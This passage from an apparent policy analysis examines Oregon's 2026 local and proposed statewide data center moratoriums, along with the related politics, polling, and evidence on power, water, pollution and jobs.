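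The outcome of that vote is unclear. On December 2, eight days after the original end date, the city's project page still described an extension as something the council "could" do. The October zoning rules continue to govern where a company can build, even if the moratorium has lapsed.

### Salem and the state land

Salem's dispute was about one project, a 75-acre data center that the California company Verrus wanted to build at the Mill Creek Corporate Center, a business park in the southeast of the city. Daily Tidings, citing city figures, put the investment at more than $5 billion, in a city whose entire tax base is $16.7 billion. The project was expected to create 75 permanent jobs and had approval for a three-year property tax exemption.

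Verrus's design would use batteries for backup power instead of the diesel generators that many Oregon data centers use, according to OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2026). The company says this makes its design cleaner and lets it operate sustainably.

Many residents first heard of the plan in the last week of July. Angry residents filled a council meeting, and secrecy was one of their complaints. On July 27, the day of Hillsboro's vote, Salem's council voted to explore a ban on nondisclosure agreements with data center companies (Salem Reporter, *Salem council votes to explore banning NDAs with data center companies*, 2026). These agreements can stop officials from telling the public who wants to build and on what terms.

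Three days later, Kotek directed the Department of Administrative Services to end the state's contract to sell about 32 acres for the project, according to *Governor Kotek Directs State to Withdraw Land for Proposed Salem Data Center* from the Oregon Governor's Office. She said she still welcomed investment, including in technology, but that growth had to make sense for the community.

A later article, the Corvallis Advocate's *Kotek Pauses Data Centers on State Land* (2026), puts Kotek's intervention in March and calls the parcel Department of Corrections land. The March date is wrong, because Dake's *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center* (2026) reported the announcement on the day it happened, Thursday, July 30. The governor's release names the Department of Administrative Services as the agency that had to end the contract, and Daily Tidings lists that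 department as the owner. The Department of Corrections may have held the land earlier, but it wasn't the seller in July.

Kotek could act quickly because the state was the seller. A landowner can decline to sell without giving 45 days' notice or proving irrevocable harm, although ending a signed contract may carry legal risks. Her power covered only the state's 32 acres, which were less than half of the planned site.

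After losing the state's land, the developers submitted plans for a data center on privately owned land. They had filed by August 1, just before a special council meeting on a citywide pause. Under the goalpost rule, that filing probably protects the project from anything the council adopted afterward, provided the application was complete when filed or Verrus completed it in time.

The council then voted unanimously to begin the process of adopting a moratorium. It could not lawfully adopt one that day because the city first had to give the state 45 days' notice. Even if the city sent the notice in the first days of August, the final hearing could not take place until mid-September. It is unconfirmed whether Salem later adopted the moratorium.

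Salem's more open approach is easier to defend before the appeals board than Hillsboro's, but it didn't stop the project that had caused the uproar. Hillsboro's secrecy seems to have kept new applications out more effectively. The statute does little to ease this trade-off because it has no provision for a short freeze during the 45 days.

Soon after the events in both cities, Kotek backed local moratoriums in early August, as the Oregon Governor's Office announced in *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development*. In September, she extended her Salem decision to state land across Oregon.

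### Hood River, Woodburn and the places that held back

Hood River, a small city on the Columbia River, adopted a data center moratorium three months before Hillsboro, although OPB described Hillsboro as the first Oregon city to adopt one. Columbia Gorge News reported that Hood River's council unanimously approved the pause on April 27, to last until December 31. Hillsboro was probably the first city with a large data center industry to adopt a moratorium.

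Hood River's pause was a precaution. Councilor Doug Stepina, who proposed it, conceded that there was "not a ton of land" in the city for data centers, according to Columbia Gorge News. But the city's code had no rules written for them, and an update was due by the fall. Stepina also worried about environmental effects and exaggerated promises of jobs.

The pause appears to conflict with the statute. Stepina's reasons sound like compelling need, which allows 120 days before an extension, but Hood River's pause was to run for about eight months. The council had asked staff for a draft only earlier in April, so 45 days can't have passed between that request and the vote. These flaws matter only if someone with a stake appeals, and the city has so little suitable land that there may be no developer who would. Walker reported in *Data center pause renewed* that the council had renewed the pause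 by November 17.

Woodburn officials gave a more conventional reason, that the city might not have enough water for data centers, according to OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026). If the city can document that, it could use the public facilities ground, which allows a longer pause and doesn't require proof of irrevocable harm. It would also have to adopt a plan to fix the shortage.

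Washington County, which surrounds Hillsboro, decided against a formal moratorium. Its commissioners planned a resolution recognizing residents' worries and described their position as "a de facto moratorium", according to Daily Tidings' *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*. They did not rule out reconsidering.

That phrase could cause the county trouble. Under the moratorium law, a local government that makes a practice of delaying or stopping permits must adopt either a formal moratorium or a public facilities strategy, unless the projects conflict with its plan or code. So the county can tell developers that they aren't welcome, but it can't routinely delay applications that meet its rules without adopting one of those measures.

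Beaverton and Tigard, in the same county, also declined to adopt a moratorium. Beaverton passed a resolution supporting a data center ban, and Tigard told its staff not to pursue a pause. Developers seemed unlikely to find room for a large data center in either city. Hood River had paused data center development despite a similar lack of land.

A council can also reject a single proposal or change its zoning permanently. In La Pine, a small city in Central Oregon, residents spoke for hours on May 27 against a proposed 20-megawatt data center before councilors voted it down. Baires (2026) reported in *A small Central Oregon town shoots down data center development* that the developer had estimated hundreds of millions of dollars in investment and hundreds of jobs. Some other Oregon cities already prohibit data centers in their codes, according to Bartholomew. These bans have no 120-day limit,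 but a city that wants to add one has to follow the normal process for changing its zoning.

The confirmed pauses are in western Oregon and the Columbia Gorge, not in Morrow, Umatilla or Crook counties, where much of the state's hyperscale capacity is already located. By contrast, the city of Umatilla declared an emergency in October over the state's permit pause, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026).

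The table below lists these local decisions as of early December 2026. It may be incomplete because small councils can act with little press coverage. A dash marks a detail that doesn't apply or is unconfirmed.

| Place | Decision and date | Length | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hood River | Adopted a pause, April 27 | To December 31 | Data center development | Renewed by November 17; new end date unconfirmed |
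| La Pine | Rejected a project, May 27 | — | One 20-megawatt data center | Rejected; no moratorium |
| Hillsboro | Adopted a pause, July 27 | 120 days, to November 24 | New and expanded data centers and battery storage as a primary use | New zoning rules approved in October; extension unconfirmed |
| Salem | Voted to begin adopting a pause, by August 11 | — | Citywide | Final adoption unconfirmed |
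| Woodburn | Adopted a pause, by September 15 | — | New data centers | Expiry date unconfirmed |
| Washington County | Declined a formal pause, after Hillsboro's vote | — | — | Resolution planned; board may reconsider |
| Beaverton | Passed a resolution supporting a ban | — | — | No formal moratorium |
| Tigard | Told staff to stand down | — | — | No moratorium |
| Umatilla (city) | Declared an emergency, October 20 | — | Opposes the state's permit pause | No local moratorium |

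## August 2026: what Kotek supported and what was left open

Kotek backed local pauses on Friday, August 7, eleven days after Hillsboro adopted one and while Salem was preparing its own. She praised the cities and said the state had no authority to do the same, but she didn't say whether she wanted the Legislature to act. Four Democratic lawmakers had proposed a three-year statewide moratorium at the start of that week.

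### The August 7 statement

Kotek made the announcement in a press release from the Oregon Governor's Office, and her reelection campaign published its own version under almost the same headline. Daily Tidings also quoted a Facebook post making the same complaint about data center companies. It reported on August 8 that Kotek had taken her position the day before, and *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* (Nanguneri, 2026) dates the campaign's release to August 7.

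In the official release, Kotek said data center companies were "taking Oregon out to an expensive dinner" and leaving the environment, communities and people "to foot the bill". This was a new version of her "cheap date" remark from July. She said she had withdrawn state land from the Salem project because Oregon needed to talk more about how to handle data centers well. She praised local governments for "calling for a pause until we can get this right".

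In the release, Kotek supported local moratoriums until officials could review the advisory committee's findings and the Legislature could consider a new legal framework in 2027. Under Oregon's moratorium law, a city that notified the state on August 7 could hold its final hearing on September 21 at the earliest. If the city based its moratorium on compelling need, the first 120 days would end on January 19, around the start of the legislative session. The city would almost certainly need an extension to keep the moratorium in place until lawmakers finished their work.

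On a statewide pause, the release says only that the state "lacks authority to enact" one. Read literally, that is too broad, because the Legislature could pass a moratorium if it had the votes. The claim makes more sense as a description of existing law, since no statute let Kotek or a state agency declare a general halt. Her office repeated the point in September, saying that the state "currently" lacked the authority, according to The Corvallis Advocate. That fall, Kotek tested how much she could stop through state land and permits instead.

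Daily Tidings reported that Kotek had referred the question of a statewide ban to her advisory committee. The official release doesn't quite support that, because it mentions the committee's findings and recommendations only in general terms and includes no request that the members consider a ban.

The committee had also just declined to consider a moratorium. At its meeting on August 4, co-chair Margaret Hoffmann said of a moratorium, "That was not our charge." States Newsroom's *Kotek data center advisors say no moratoriums, call for more state-local partnership* (2026) reported on August 6 that the committee would not recommend one of any sort. Kotek could have added the question to the committee's work, as she had added tax policy in February. She may have meant to leave the statewide question to the committee, but its co-chair had said three days earlier that a moratorium was outside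 its charge.

### Do the same reasons support a statewide pause?

Kotek's complaint about who pays applies well beyond the cities that host data centers. A household can help pay for power lines that serve a data center in another city. Tax exemptions also affect other places, which is why the state's largest teachers' union joined the lawsuit over Hillsboro's. If these costs justify a pause in one city, they justify a statewide pause at least as well.

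But they may not justify a pause. The state could make companies pay more while construction continues, as the POWER Act was already doing for Portland General Electric's customers. In Tina for Oregon's release, *Governor Tina Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development*, campaign spokesman Federico Araujo said Oregonians wanted data centers to cover their share of the costs, commit to clean energy and track their power and water use. The state could require all three without stopping any projects.

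Kotek's other main reason was that governments needed time to "get this right". Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium works only if governments also gather data, make the industry more transparent and get lawmakers, companies and residents to work together. A city can use a pause to rewrite its zoning code, as Hillsboro did, but it has little power over electricity rates or state tax law, so the state needs the time to work on those.

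Small places may also struggle to use a pause. Emily Waldron of the Data Center Defiance Coalition, an Oregon group that wants a statewide moratorium, said rural communities had not been able to update their codes for the influx of data centers. "Only the state can give us enough time," she said in Food & Water Watch's *Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Oregon law lets a rural county pause for longer than a city if it has a work plan and a schedule, but the county still has to write the findings and the new code.

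Another argument for a statewide pause is that a city or county moratorium may push data centers into a neighboring area with weaker protections, according to *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group. This is plausible in Oregon, though probably not for every project. A company that wants to be near Portland's networks and customers may not see Morrow County as a substitute for Hillsboro, and nearby Beaverton and Tigard have little room for a large site.

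The best reason to support local pauses rather than a statewide one is that Oregon communities disagree about data centers. Kotek had said in July that growth must make sense for the community, and many officials in Umatilla County and Prineville think it does for theirs. A statewide pause would override them, while a local pause applies only where a council or county commission votes for it. Kotek didn't make this argument in the release, though it fits her praise for local governments.

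Kotek said she lacked the legal authority to order a statewide pause, but that doesn't explain why she didn't ask the Legislature for one. She did ask on September 8, telling a rally outside the Capitol, "I support a moratorium until we make sure that any data center development" happens on Oregon's terms, according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). The Legislature had the same power to pass a moratorium in August, so her lack of authority can't have been the only reason she held back. She had also said for months that she would wait for the committee, which she stopped doing in September.

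In a television interview that Nanguneri quoted in late August, Kotek supported data center growth if companies got energy, water, wages and community benefits right, saying, "I think we should over time". She planned to introduce a bill in 2027 on energy use, water use and labor standards. Her spokesman, Luke Harkins, said the bill would cover more once the committee had finished.

### The three-year moratorium

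Tammy Carpenter, a Democrat running for a state House seat in Beaverton, made the lawmakers' proposal public in a news release on Monday, August 3. News outlets reported it the next day, which is the date some later accounts use. *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon* (Baumhardt, 2026) lists four sponsors: Sens. Jeff Golden of Ashland and Courtney Neron Misslin of Wilsonville, and Reps. Lesly Muñoz of Woodburn and Farrah Chaichi of Beaverton. Carpenter supported the proposal, as did Myrna Muñoz, Lesly Muñoz's sister and a state Senate candidate from Hillsboro. Both candidates had won Democratic primaries in May, largely by opposing data centers. Carpenter was also a plaintiff in the lawsuit over Hillsboro's tax exemptions.

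The sponsors planned to introduce the bill in the session beginning in January 2027. They cited demand for energy and water, the loss of farmland, unfair taxes, too few benefits for communities and the industry's secrecy. Lesly Muñoz said she wanted Oregon to be a national leader in health care, schools and housing, "not in data center construction". VanderHart (2026) pointed out in *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* that Oregon doesn't lead the nation in building data centers. Supporters included the Oregon Working Families Party, the Democratic Socialists of America, several conservation groups and some farm owners.

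The scope of the proposal, which supporters called the Responsible Data Center Development Act, was vague. Baumhardt describes a pause on new "large" data centers but gives no size threshold or exemptions. Food & Water Watch, one of the groups behind the September rally, wanted the pause to cover "new and expanding large-scale" data centers. In *Take Action*, a form letter to legislators, Columbia Riverkeeper asks for a three-year moratorium on "data center development" and doesn't mention size.

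One possible model is a bill with the same name that New York's legislature passed. It would stop new permits for one year for data centers with a peak load above 20 megawatts, according to New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Oregon lawmakers would be familiar with that threshold because the POWER Act already uses it to define very large customers. It would cover the average planned hyperscale facility and leave out nearly all the small telecommunications and retail ones.

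Whether the pause covers expansions could matter as much as the threshold. Companies often add buildings or replace equipment at sites they already own, and many of the spring applications for tax exemptions in Hillsboro seemed to be for upgrades. A pause that covered only new sites would allow much of that work to continue.

The main argument for a three-year pause is uncertainty. Columbia Riverkeeper's letter says that the full economic and environmental impact of data centers "remains unknown" and that the state must assess the burden before it allows more. Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action, which works in northeast Oregon, argued that data centers "aren't waiting around for us to solve the problems they're causing". These are reasons to pause, but they don't show that the studies would take three years. Still, one year might not be enough if lawmakers wanted to finish the research, pass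 new laws and give agencies time to write rules before applications resumed.

Golden told Baumhardt that the politics had changed since the spring, when the Legislature rejected his plan to bar data centers from property tax breaks. The National Conference of State Legislatures had counted 15 states that had proposed moratoriums in the past year. The climate news site Heatmap had found more than 500 local policies across the country to ban or restrict data centers, 40 percent of them passed since June 1.

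The lawmakers' proposal went much further than what Kotek had endorsed. In September, according to The Corvallis Advocate, she still did not support a pause as long or as broad as the demonstrators wanted. *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co* (Brannan, 2026) reported on December 2 that the proposal remained, after the November election, the main state-level goal of data center skeptics who had won seats in Washington County.

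### The committee's alternative

Construction continued while the advisory committee considered how to regulate data centers. At the August 4 meeting, members mostly agreed that companies and local governments should disclose more about tax savings, jobs, water and energy. "You can't manage what you can't measure," Hoffmann said. States Newsroom reported that figures on tax savings and details about jobs and wages were hard to get, partly because local governments make most of the deals.

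Members also wanted to use the data center boom to attract private investment in the power system. One idea was to require developers to build large battery storage or clean energy projects that would serve local people as well as the data center. This could add storage or clean energy that a moratorium wouldn't, but only if companies were still willing to build data centers under the new terms.

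The state could require companies to publish their water and energy use during a moratorium, then use the figures to write permanent rules. The disagreement was over whether construction should continue while the state collected this information. The committee ruled out a moratorium before it wrote its recommendations, which left that question for Kotek and the Legislature to decide.

### Drazan's position

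Christine Drazan, the Republican state senator running against Kotek, held a similar position in early August. She said the state should respect cities' wishes about data centers within their boundaries, and VanderHart described her as "relatively muted" on the issue. According to Nanguneri, she supported communities that declined to host data centers but opposed an "arbitrary moratorium". Neither candidate was calling for a statewide pause. Kotek said the state lacked the authority to impose one, while Drazan objected to the policy itself.

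Drazan criticized the tax breaks, which Daily Tidings put at more than $450 million a year, but didn't call for their repeal. OPB's *Christine Drazan heads to downtown Portland to promise voters better days ahead* (2026) reported that she held a press conference in Portland on August 25 about her "Drazan Plan", which didn't directly address data centers. Asked about them, she said she supported tax-break programs that helped communities and a wide range of industries. She also said the rules for enterprise zones had made it "uniquely possible for data centers to take advantage of them". She would not roll back the existing incentives.

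Two days later Drazan attacked Kotek's record, saying that Kotek had supported "tax giveaways" for more than a decade and that Oregon could not "continue to be the Wild West for data center development". Nanguneri traces the charge to a 2012 bill that Kotek voted for as a state representative. The bill ensured that technology companies with data centers in enterprise zones would owe tax only on their physical assets, not on the value of their brand or network. In early September Drazan ran an ad suggesting that Kotek had "rolled out the red carpet for data centers".

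This criticism had some truth, given the 2012 vote and Kotek's resistance in February to excluding data centers from her own tax bill. But it also applied to Drazan. In the 2026 session, she voted against a proposal to stop Oregon's tax code from following a federal rule that lets businesses deduct the full cost of equipment at once. Data centers buy a lot of equipment, so they stood to benefit from her vote.

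Kotek's campaign focused on Drazan's vote against the POWER Act. Its August 7 release also criticized Drazan for taking money from oil companies and promising to repeal the order behind the state's main program for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. John Horvick of the polling firm DHM Research wasn't surprised that the candidates were blaming each other for data centers and called it "basic blocking and tackling".

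Drazan initially opposed a moratorium, but by October 13 both candidates publicly supported one, according to OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026). Each was attacking the other for not cracking down earlier.

### What the DHM poll asked

The best-known evidence of public support for a pause was a poll that DHM Research, a nonpartisan firm in Lake Oswego, conducted and paid for itself. The firm surveyed 600 registered voters from July 23 to 28, either by live phone interview or through an online questionnaire linked in a text message. The margin of error was 4 percentage points. Hillsboro adopted its moratorium on July 27, and Kotek cancelled the Salem land sale after the survey ended.

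The results below come from DHM Research's *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026), in which respondents said whether they supported or opposed each of several positions that "elected officials in Oregon may take."

| Policy | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Place a temporary halt on new AI data center construction" | 49% | 17% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
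| Provide tax breaks to attract AI data centers and the jobs they bring | 6% | 15% | 18% | 55% | 6% |

In total, 66 percent supported a halt and 25 percent opposed it. On tax breaks, 73 percent were opposed and 21 percent were in favor, even though the question mentioned the construction and technology jobs that data centers bring, which is the usual argument for the tax breaks.

The poll question about a halt doesn't specify who would impose it or how long it would last. Daily Tidings reported that two-thirds of voters favored a statewide moratorium, and Brannan wrote that 66 percent wanted cities to ban construction, but neither "statewide" nor "cities" appears in the question. KLCC mistakenly gave the figure as 36 percent. The poll is good evidence that most voters wanted some kind of pause, but it can't show whether they preferred Kotek's August position or the three-year moratorium.

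The question was also about AI data centers, although many of Oregon's facilities do other kinds of computing. Opinions about AI seem to have influenced the answers. DHM Research's *Oregonians Want Limits on Data Centers and AI* reports that 81 percent of people with a negative view of AI supported a halt, compared with 40 percent of those with a positive view. A pause on data centers in general might have drawn somewhat less support.

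Support for a halt was 77 percent among Democrats and 51 percent among Republicans. The poll doesn't establish that most Republicans favored a halt, because about 144 took part, which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 points for that group. The firm had also just asked everyone which party was more likely to support each policy, which may have encouraged some people to answer as loyal Democrats or Republicans.

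In the poll, 59 percent of voters said Republicans were more likely to offer tax breaks to data centers and 18 percent said Democrats were, despite Kotek's own record. This may help explain why Drazan worked so hard to tie the tax breaks to Kotek.

Public opinion barely changed over the next two months. In a later DHM poll for OPB, nearly two-thirds of likely voters favored a temporary ban, and more than 70 percent opposed having a data center built near their home.

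### Objections from companies, unions and rural officials

The industry's main argument was that a moratorium would "send a signal that Oregon is closed for business", in the words of Khara Boender, a spokesperson for the trade group Data Center Coalition. She said the signal would also reach companies planning other large projects, according to News Register's *Lawmakers propose moratorium on large data centers in Oregon* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft didn't respond to the reporter's request for comment.

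A sudden three-year halt could well make other investors nervous, especially if they thought lawmakers might target their industry next. But data centers compete with other businesses for land, as Hillsboro's economic development director had told the advisory committee. A pause might leave more industrial sites for factories that employ more people.

Amazon sent two executives to a hearing in Salem in September to make its own case to lawmakers. The company had spent years building relationships with local officials. In July 2023, for example, a representative wrote to congratulate Kelly Doherty less than a month after she joined the commission that runs the Port of Morrow, and offered to introduce her to the same two executives.

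Building trades unions, whose members build the data centers, objected that the industry provides vital construction jobs, according to Daily Tidings. This argument is stronger against a statewide pause than a local one. If Hillsboro stops issuing approvals for 120 days, electricians can finish projects already under way or look for work elsewhere in Oregon. During a three-year statewide pause, those projects would run out, and workers would have fewer places in the state to find work.

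Rural officials said data centers had brought jobs to places that badly needed them. Dan Dorran, the Umatilla County commissioner on Kotek's committee, and officials from Blue Mountain Community College said technology companies were hiring students from certificate, degree and apprenticeship programs before they graduated. States Newsroom reported that the committee seemed fairly convinced by the economic case made by Dorran and Prineville officials.

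Kotek's August position left Umatilla County and Prineville free not to adopt a pause. In September, local officials in Eastern Oregon told OPB that her push was unlikely to slow expansion there. A statewide moratorium would be much worse for them because it would stop new projects in communities that wanted data centers.

Not everyone in the region agreed with its officials, however. Jim Doherty, a rancher and former Morrow County commissioner, spoke at the September rally for a statewide moratorium. The DHM poll found that 73 percent of voters outside the Portland area and the Willamette Valley opposed tax breaks for data centers, about the same as in the rest of the state. But that group included only about 190 people spread across the coast, southern Oregon and everything east of the Cascades, so the result is weak evidence of opinion in the few counties where data centers are a major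 part of the economy.

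## What the state learned about power, water, jobs and taxes

When Kotek backed local pauses in August 2026, the state had little evidence to judge them by. In September, her advisory committee published 20 pages of "preliminary learnings and questions", and ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia finished their study of the data center industry. Neither group took a position on a pause, but their figures, along with testimony the committee heard in June, can be used to test many of the arguments on both sides.

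### The committee's document of September 10

Kotek originally wanted a cost-benefit analysis from the committee by mid-September, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026). Shortly before it was due, she told members to summarize their findings for the public first and send her final recommendations by the end of the year, after the November election.

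Her reason for the change is unclear. The new schedule meant she wouldn't have to accept or reject recommendations during the campaign. But the committee was already working on a more modest document. Its August 4 agenda set aside time to identify "key questions/considerations" for a "Preliminary Findings Report" (Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee, 2026). Members also lacked basic figures on water use and tax savings, and could hardly have added up the costs and benefits without them.

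Newsberg (2026) reported that the August plan included a final public meeting on September 23, but the last meeting on the State of Oregon's list is on August 4. People had 45 days, until October 24, to comment in writing.

Members still wanted more disclosure, as they had in August. They seem to have agreed that Oregon needs closer oversight of the industry and a central record of each data center's type, resource use and tax breaks. Companies' nondisclosure agreements had kept much of this information from them. Members left most of the policy choices open, including how to turn the industry's growth into investment in the power system.

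The committee had received more than 700 written comments and heard nine hours of testimony. About 90 percent of commenters opposed data centers, and utility bills were their most common concern. These people chose to take part, and few of them lived in the eastern counties where many data centers are, so the DHM poll is a better guide to public opinion.

Members also described most of Oregon's data centers as small and not oriented toward AI. They may be right about AI, since many of the buildings predate the AI boom. But the claim that most are small is hard to reconcile with the ECOnorthwest study, in which 67 of the 111 operating facilities are hyperscale.

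### How the researchers studied the industry

The Lemelson Foundation, a Portland philanthropy, paid for the ECOnorthwest study. Wirkkala and Ferreira combined S&P Global's commercial database of data centers with confidential employment records, county tax records, maps, public utility and water data, and interviews. They did not try to decide whether data centers are good or bad for Oregon.

Wirkkala and Ferreira showed the committee the electricity, job and tax revenue figures below on July 31 and labeled them preliminary. The job figures are probably more reliable than the electricity figures, because the researchers started with payroll data that employers report to the state. For electricity, they started with each building's computing capacity and had to estimate how much of it companies use.

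They counted only projects they could identify, which makes future growth look fairly modest. The 32 planned facilities would add about 31 percent to the industry's floor space statewide, with increases of 80 percent in western Oregon and 12 percent in the east. By contrast, Brannan cited reporting by The Oregonian that the industry's footprint of roughly 2,000 acres could more than quadruple. The committee wrote that companies had proposed about 9,000 acres of development.

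Land area and floor space measure different things, but the larger figures probably also include projects at a much earlier stage. In April, state planners described a similar acreage as inquiries, and companies often inquire about land they never build on. A pause looks more urgent if most of those 9,000 acres are likely to become data centers than if companies build only the 32 facilities in the study.

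### Electricity

Oregon's data centers used an estimated 14.0 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and Wirkkala and Ferreira expected them to use 24.8 by 2030. That would raise their average draw from about 1,600 megawatts to about 2,800. The 2025 figure is plausible because the Harvard-led study of hyperscale sites estimated that Oregon's largest data centers alone used about 11 terawatt-hours.

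The researchers started with the power capacity of a facility's computers, estimated how much of it was in use, and added the energy for cooling and other support. A data center with 50 megawatts of computers would draw 45.5 megawatts on average, or about 0.4 terawatt-hours a year, assuming that the computers run at 70 percent of capacity on average and that cooling and other support add 30 percent (a PUE of 1.3). If the computers ran at 50 percent of capacity, the total would fall by more than a quarter, so a statewide forecast depends heavily on the estimate of how much capacity is in use.

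Their slides also compare data centers' future demand with Oregon's 2025 electricity use, which makes the industry's future share look too high. If the state used 60 terawatt-hours in 2025, a round figure assumed for this example, the data centers' 24.8 terawatt-hours would be 41 percent of that. But their own growth would raise the state's total to about 71 terawatt-hours by 2030, so their share would be 35 percent, still very large for one industry.

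The Northwest may not have enough power for this growth. The consulting firm E3 found that the region's needs could exceed its supply by 18 gigawatts by 2035, according to OPB's *Data center uncertainty is making power grid planning difficult, experts say* (2026). Arne Olsen, a senior partner at the firm, said the estimates could have been much higher if the study had assumed faster data center construction. A pause would slow the growth in demand while utilities added supply.

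A short local pause wouldn't help the power supply much, because utilities need years to build power plants and transmission lines. A three-year statewide pause might help more, but Oregon shares a regional grid with its neighbors, so a company that built in Washington state instead could still draw on the same limited supply.

The forecast could also be too high even without a pause. In August, *Oregon Data Centers*, an S&P Global analysis (Thompson and Lenoir, 2026), reported that developers in Hillsboro were running short of suitable land and renewable power. Some active projects there had struggled to get enough electricity to run at full size.

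Household bills are a separate problem from supply. At the committee's June meeting, staff from the Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises governments on energy policy, explained that a new customer raises everyone else's costs when it pays less than it costs to serve. In a hypothetical case, if a utility spends 9 cents to supply each extra kilowatt-hour and charges a data center 8 cents, other customers have to cover the remaining cent.

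Utilities can fix this through their rates, as Portland General Electric began to do in July under the POWER Act. Umatilla Electric Cooperative already has its own rules for charging data centers. Its president, Robert Echenrode, showed the committee charts in which the cooperative's residential rates stayed below wider benchmarks and called the difference a "data center dividend", according to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *Data Centers, Energy Affordability, Revenue, and Incentives* (2026). The charts support his claim that growth hasn't made the cooperative's rates unusually high, but they don't show that data centers lowered them, since cooperatives in the Northwest can also buy inexpensive power from federal dams.

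Better rates wouldn't resolve concerns about emissions. Oregon's clean electricity law, which requires utilities to cut their emissions over time, doesn't apply to consumer-owned utilities like Echenrode's. They only have to report their emissions. Neither a city pause in Hillsboro nor the POWER Act can change that, but the Legislature could extend the law to cover these utilities, with or without a pause.

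### Water

The researchers' July slides include a forecast for electricity but no statewide total for water. Wirkkala and Ferreira told the committee that information was scarce and that data centers of similar size could use very different amounts, depending on how they were cooled. Since most of them use city water, a city may know how much its data centers use while state officials and neighboring towns don't. (One slide mistakenly lists evaporative cooling, along with air cooling, as having the lowest direct water use.)

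The environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper (2026), which opposes new data centers, estimated that a 100-megawatt data center consumes 100 million gallons of water a year, enough for the household needs of 2,500 people. The same amount could irrigate about 100 acres for a season, assuming three feet of water. That is a small share of the water used in a large farming region, but a city of 10,000 people might need new wells or pipes to supply it.

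The time of year also matters, because an annual average can miss a water shortage in August. The committee found that data centers in some parts of Oregon compete for water with farms that need it for seasonal irrigation, in places where people already hold rights to more water than is available.

A data center's indirect water use depends on the type of power plant that supplies its electricity. Nuclear, coal and some gas plants use water for cooling, while wind and solar farms use much less.

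Concerns about water justify a local pause better than a statewide one. A city near the limit of its water supply, as Woodburn officials feared theirs was, has more reason than a city with plenty of water to wait until it knows how much a new data center would need. A reporting law would help both cities without a pause, though a pause might give companies more reason to disclose their water use, because they would have more to gain from new rules.

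### Pollution in the Lower Umatilla Basin

Committee members considered water quantity a bigger issue than water quality. That may be fair for Oregon as a whole, but it fits the Lower Umatilla Basin poorly, the part of Morrow and Umatilla counties where many of the largest data centers are.

Nitrate has polluted the basin's groundwater for decades. It comes mainly from fertilizer on irrigated farmland, but also from livestock, food processing and septic systems. Nitrate in drinking water is especially dangerous to infants because it reduces how much oxygen their blood can carry. The state declared the basin a groundwater management area in 1990, and Morrow County's commissioners declared an emergency over contaminated wells in 2022.

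Data centers can make the nitrate problem worse without adding any nitrate, because evaporation concentrates what is already in the water. In a hypothetical example, a data center takes in 4 million gallons of water with 8 milligrams of nitrate per liter, which is below the federal drinking water limit of 10. If 3 million gallons evaporate during cooling, all the nitrate stays in the remaining million gallons, at 32 milligrams per liter.

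The Port of Morrow, an industrial park near Boardman, has collected wastewater from food processors and data centers and sent it to farms for irrigation. Crops can take up some of the nitrogen in the wastewater, but the rest can sink back into the groundwater. DEQ has fined the port for putting too much nitrogen on fields.

Residents who can't drink from their wells have a strong case for stopping new discharges until DEQ knows they won't add to the pollution. But a ban on new data centers wouldn't clean up the aquifer, because farms are the main source of the pollution and existing facilities would keep operating. DEQ could address data centers' share more directly by requiring treatment or limiting how much wastewater goes onto fields. Unlike a moratorium, these rules could also cover food processors.

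Air pollution is another local risk that wouldn't show up in a statewide average. Data centers' diesel generators emit pollutants that can cause cancer, asthma and heart disease, OPB reported, but Oregon's air regulators had not modeled the risk from the industry's growth. OPB's reporters used pollution permits to estimate what the basin's data centers would emit in a blackout, and asked regulators and industry analysts to check the results. That is a reasonable way to estimate a rare event, but it doesn't replace a state study of how the smoke would spread and who would breathe it. Such a study could begin at once, and a pause on new generators would keep the risk from growing in the meantime.

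### Jobs

Wirkkala and Ferreira estimate that about 2,630 people work in running Oregon's data centers, around 0.2 percent of the state's workforce. This excludes contractors, temporary construction workers and corporate staff. The jobs pay well. The researchers' figure for labor income works out to about $236,000 per worker, though labor income usually includes benefits as well as wages.

About 2,200 of the jobs data centers create are in eastern Oregon, where they account for 1.2 percent of employment and 4.6 percent of wages. They make up about 15 percent of all jobs in Morrow County, but about 0.09 percent in Washington County.

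The industry's supporters can also cite a much larger figure, that almost one in 100 Oregon jobs is related to data centers. It comes from an economic model that also counts construction workers, suppliers, and jobs at the businesses where all these employees spend their pay. The model counts roughly 10,400 jobs tied to operations and 10,500 to construction. Such models measure the activity connected with an industry and do not subtract what people would have done otherwise. Without the data centers, some of the electricians would have found other work, and a factory might have hired people on the same land.

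Semiconductor manufacturing, another industry that needs large sites and gets public incentives, accounts for 2.2 percent of Oregon's jobs and 5.4 percent of its wages. This supports Hillsboro's worry about using its last industrial land for data centers. The comparison is less relevant in Morrow County, where a chip factory may not be an alternative.

A pause on new data centers would mostly affect construction workers and leave the permanent jobs in place. Recent projects directly supported about 3,900 construction-related jobs a year, more than the number of people who run the data centers. The model estimates that data centers account for 5.9 percent of the state's construction industry, including indirect effects.

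Future projects may bring fewer permanent jobs for the power they use. The researchers estimated the total effect, including suppliers and workers' spending, for two typical facilities:

| Type | Average power | Jobs during construction | Jobs during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale | 30 megawatts | 730 | 46 |
| Hyperscale | 50 megawatts | 1,200 | 209 |

Most of the planned facilities are wholesale, and most are in western Oregon. A council there considering a pause can expect each facility to support dozens rather than hundreds of long-term jobs.

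### The $450 million estimate

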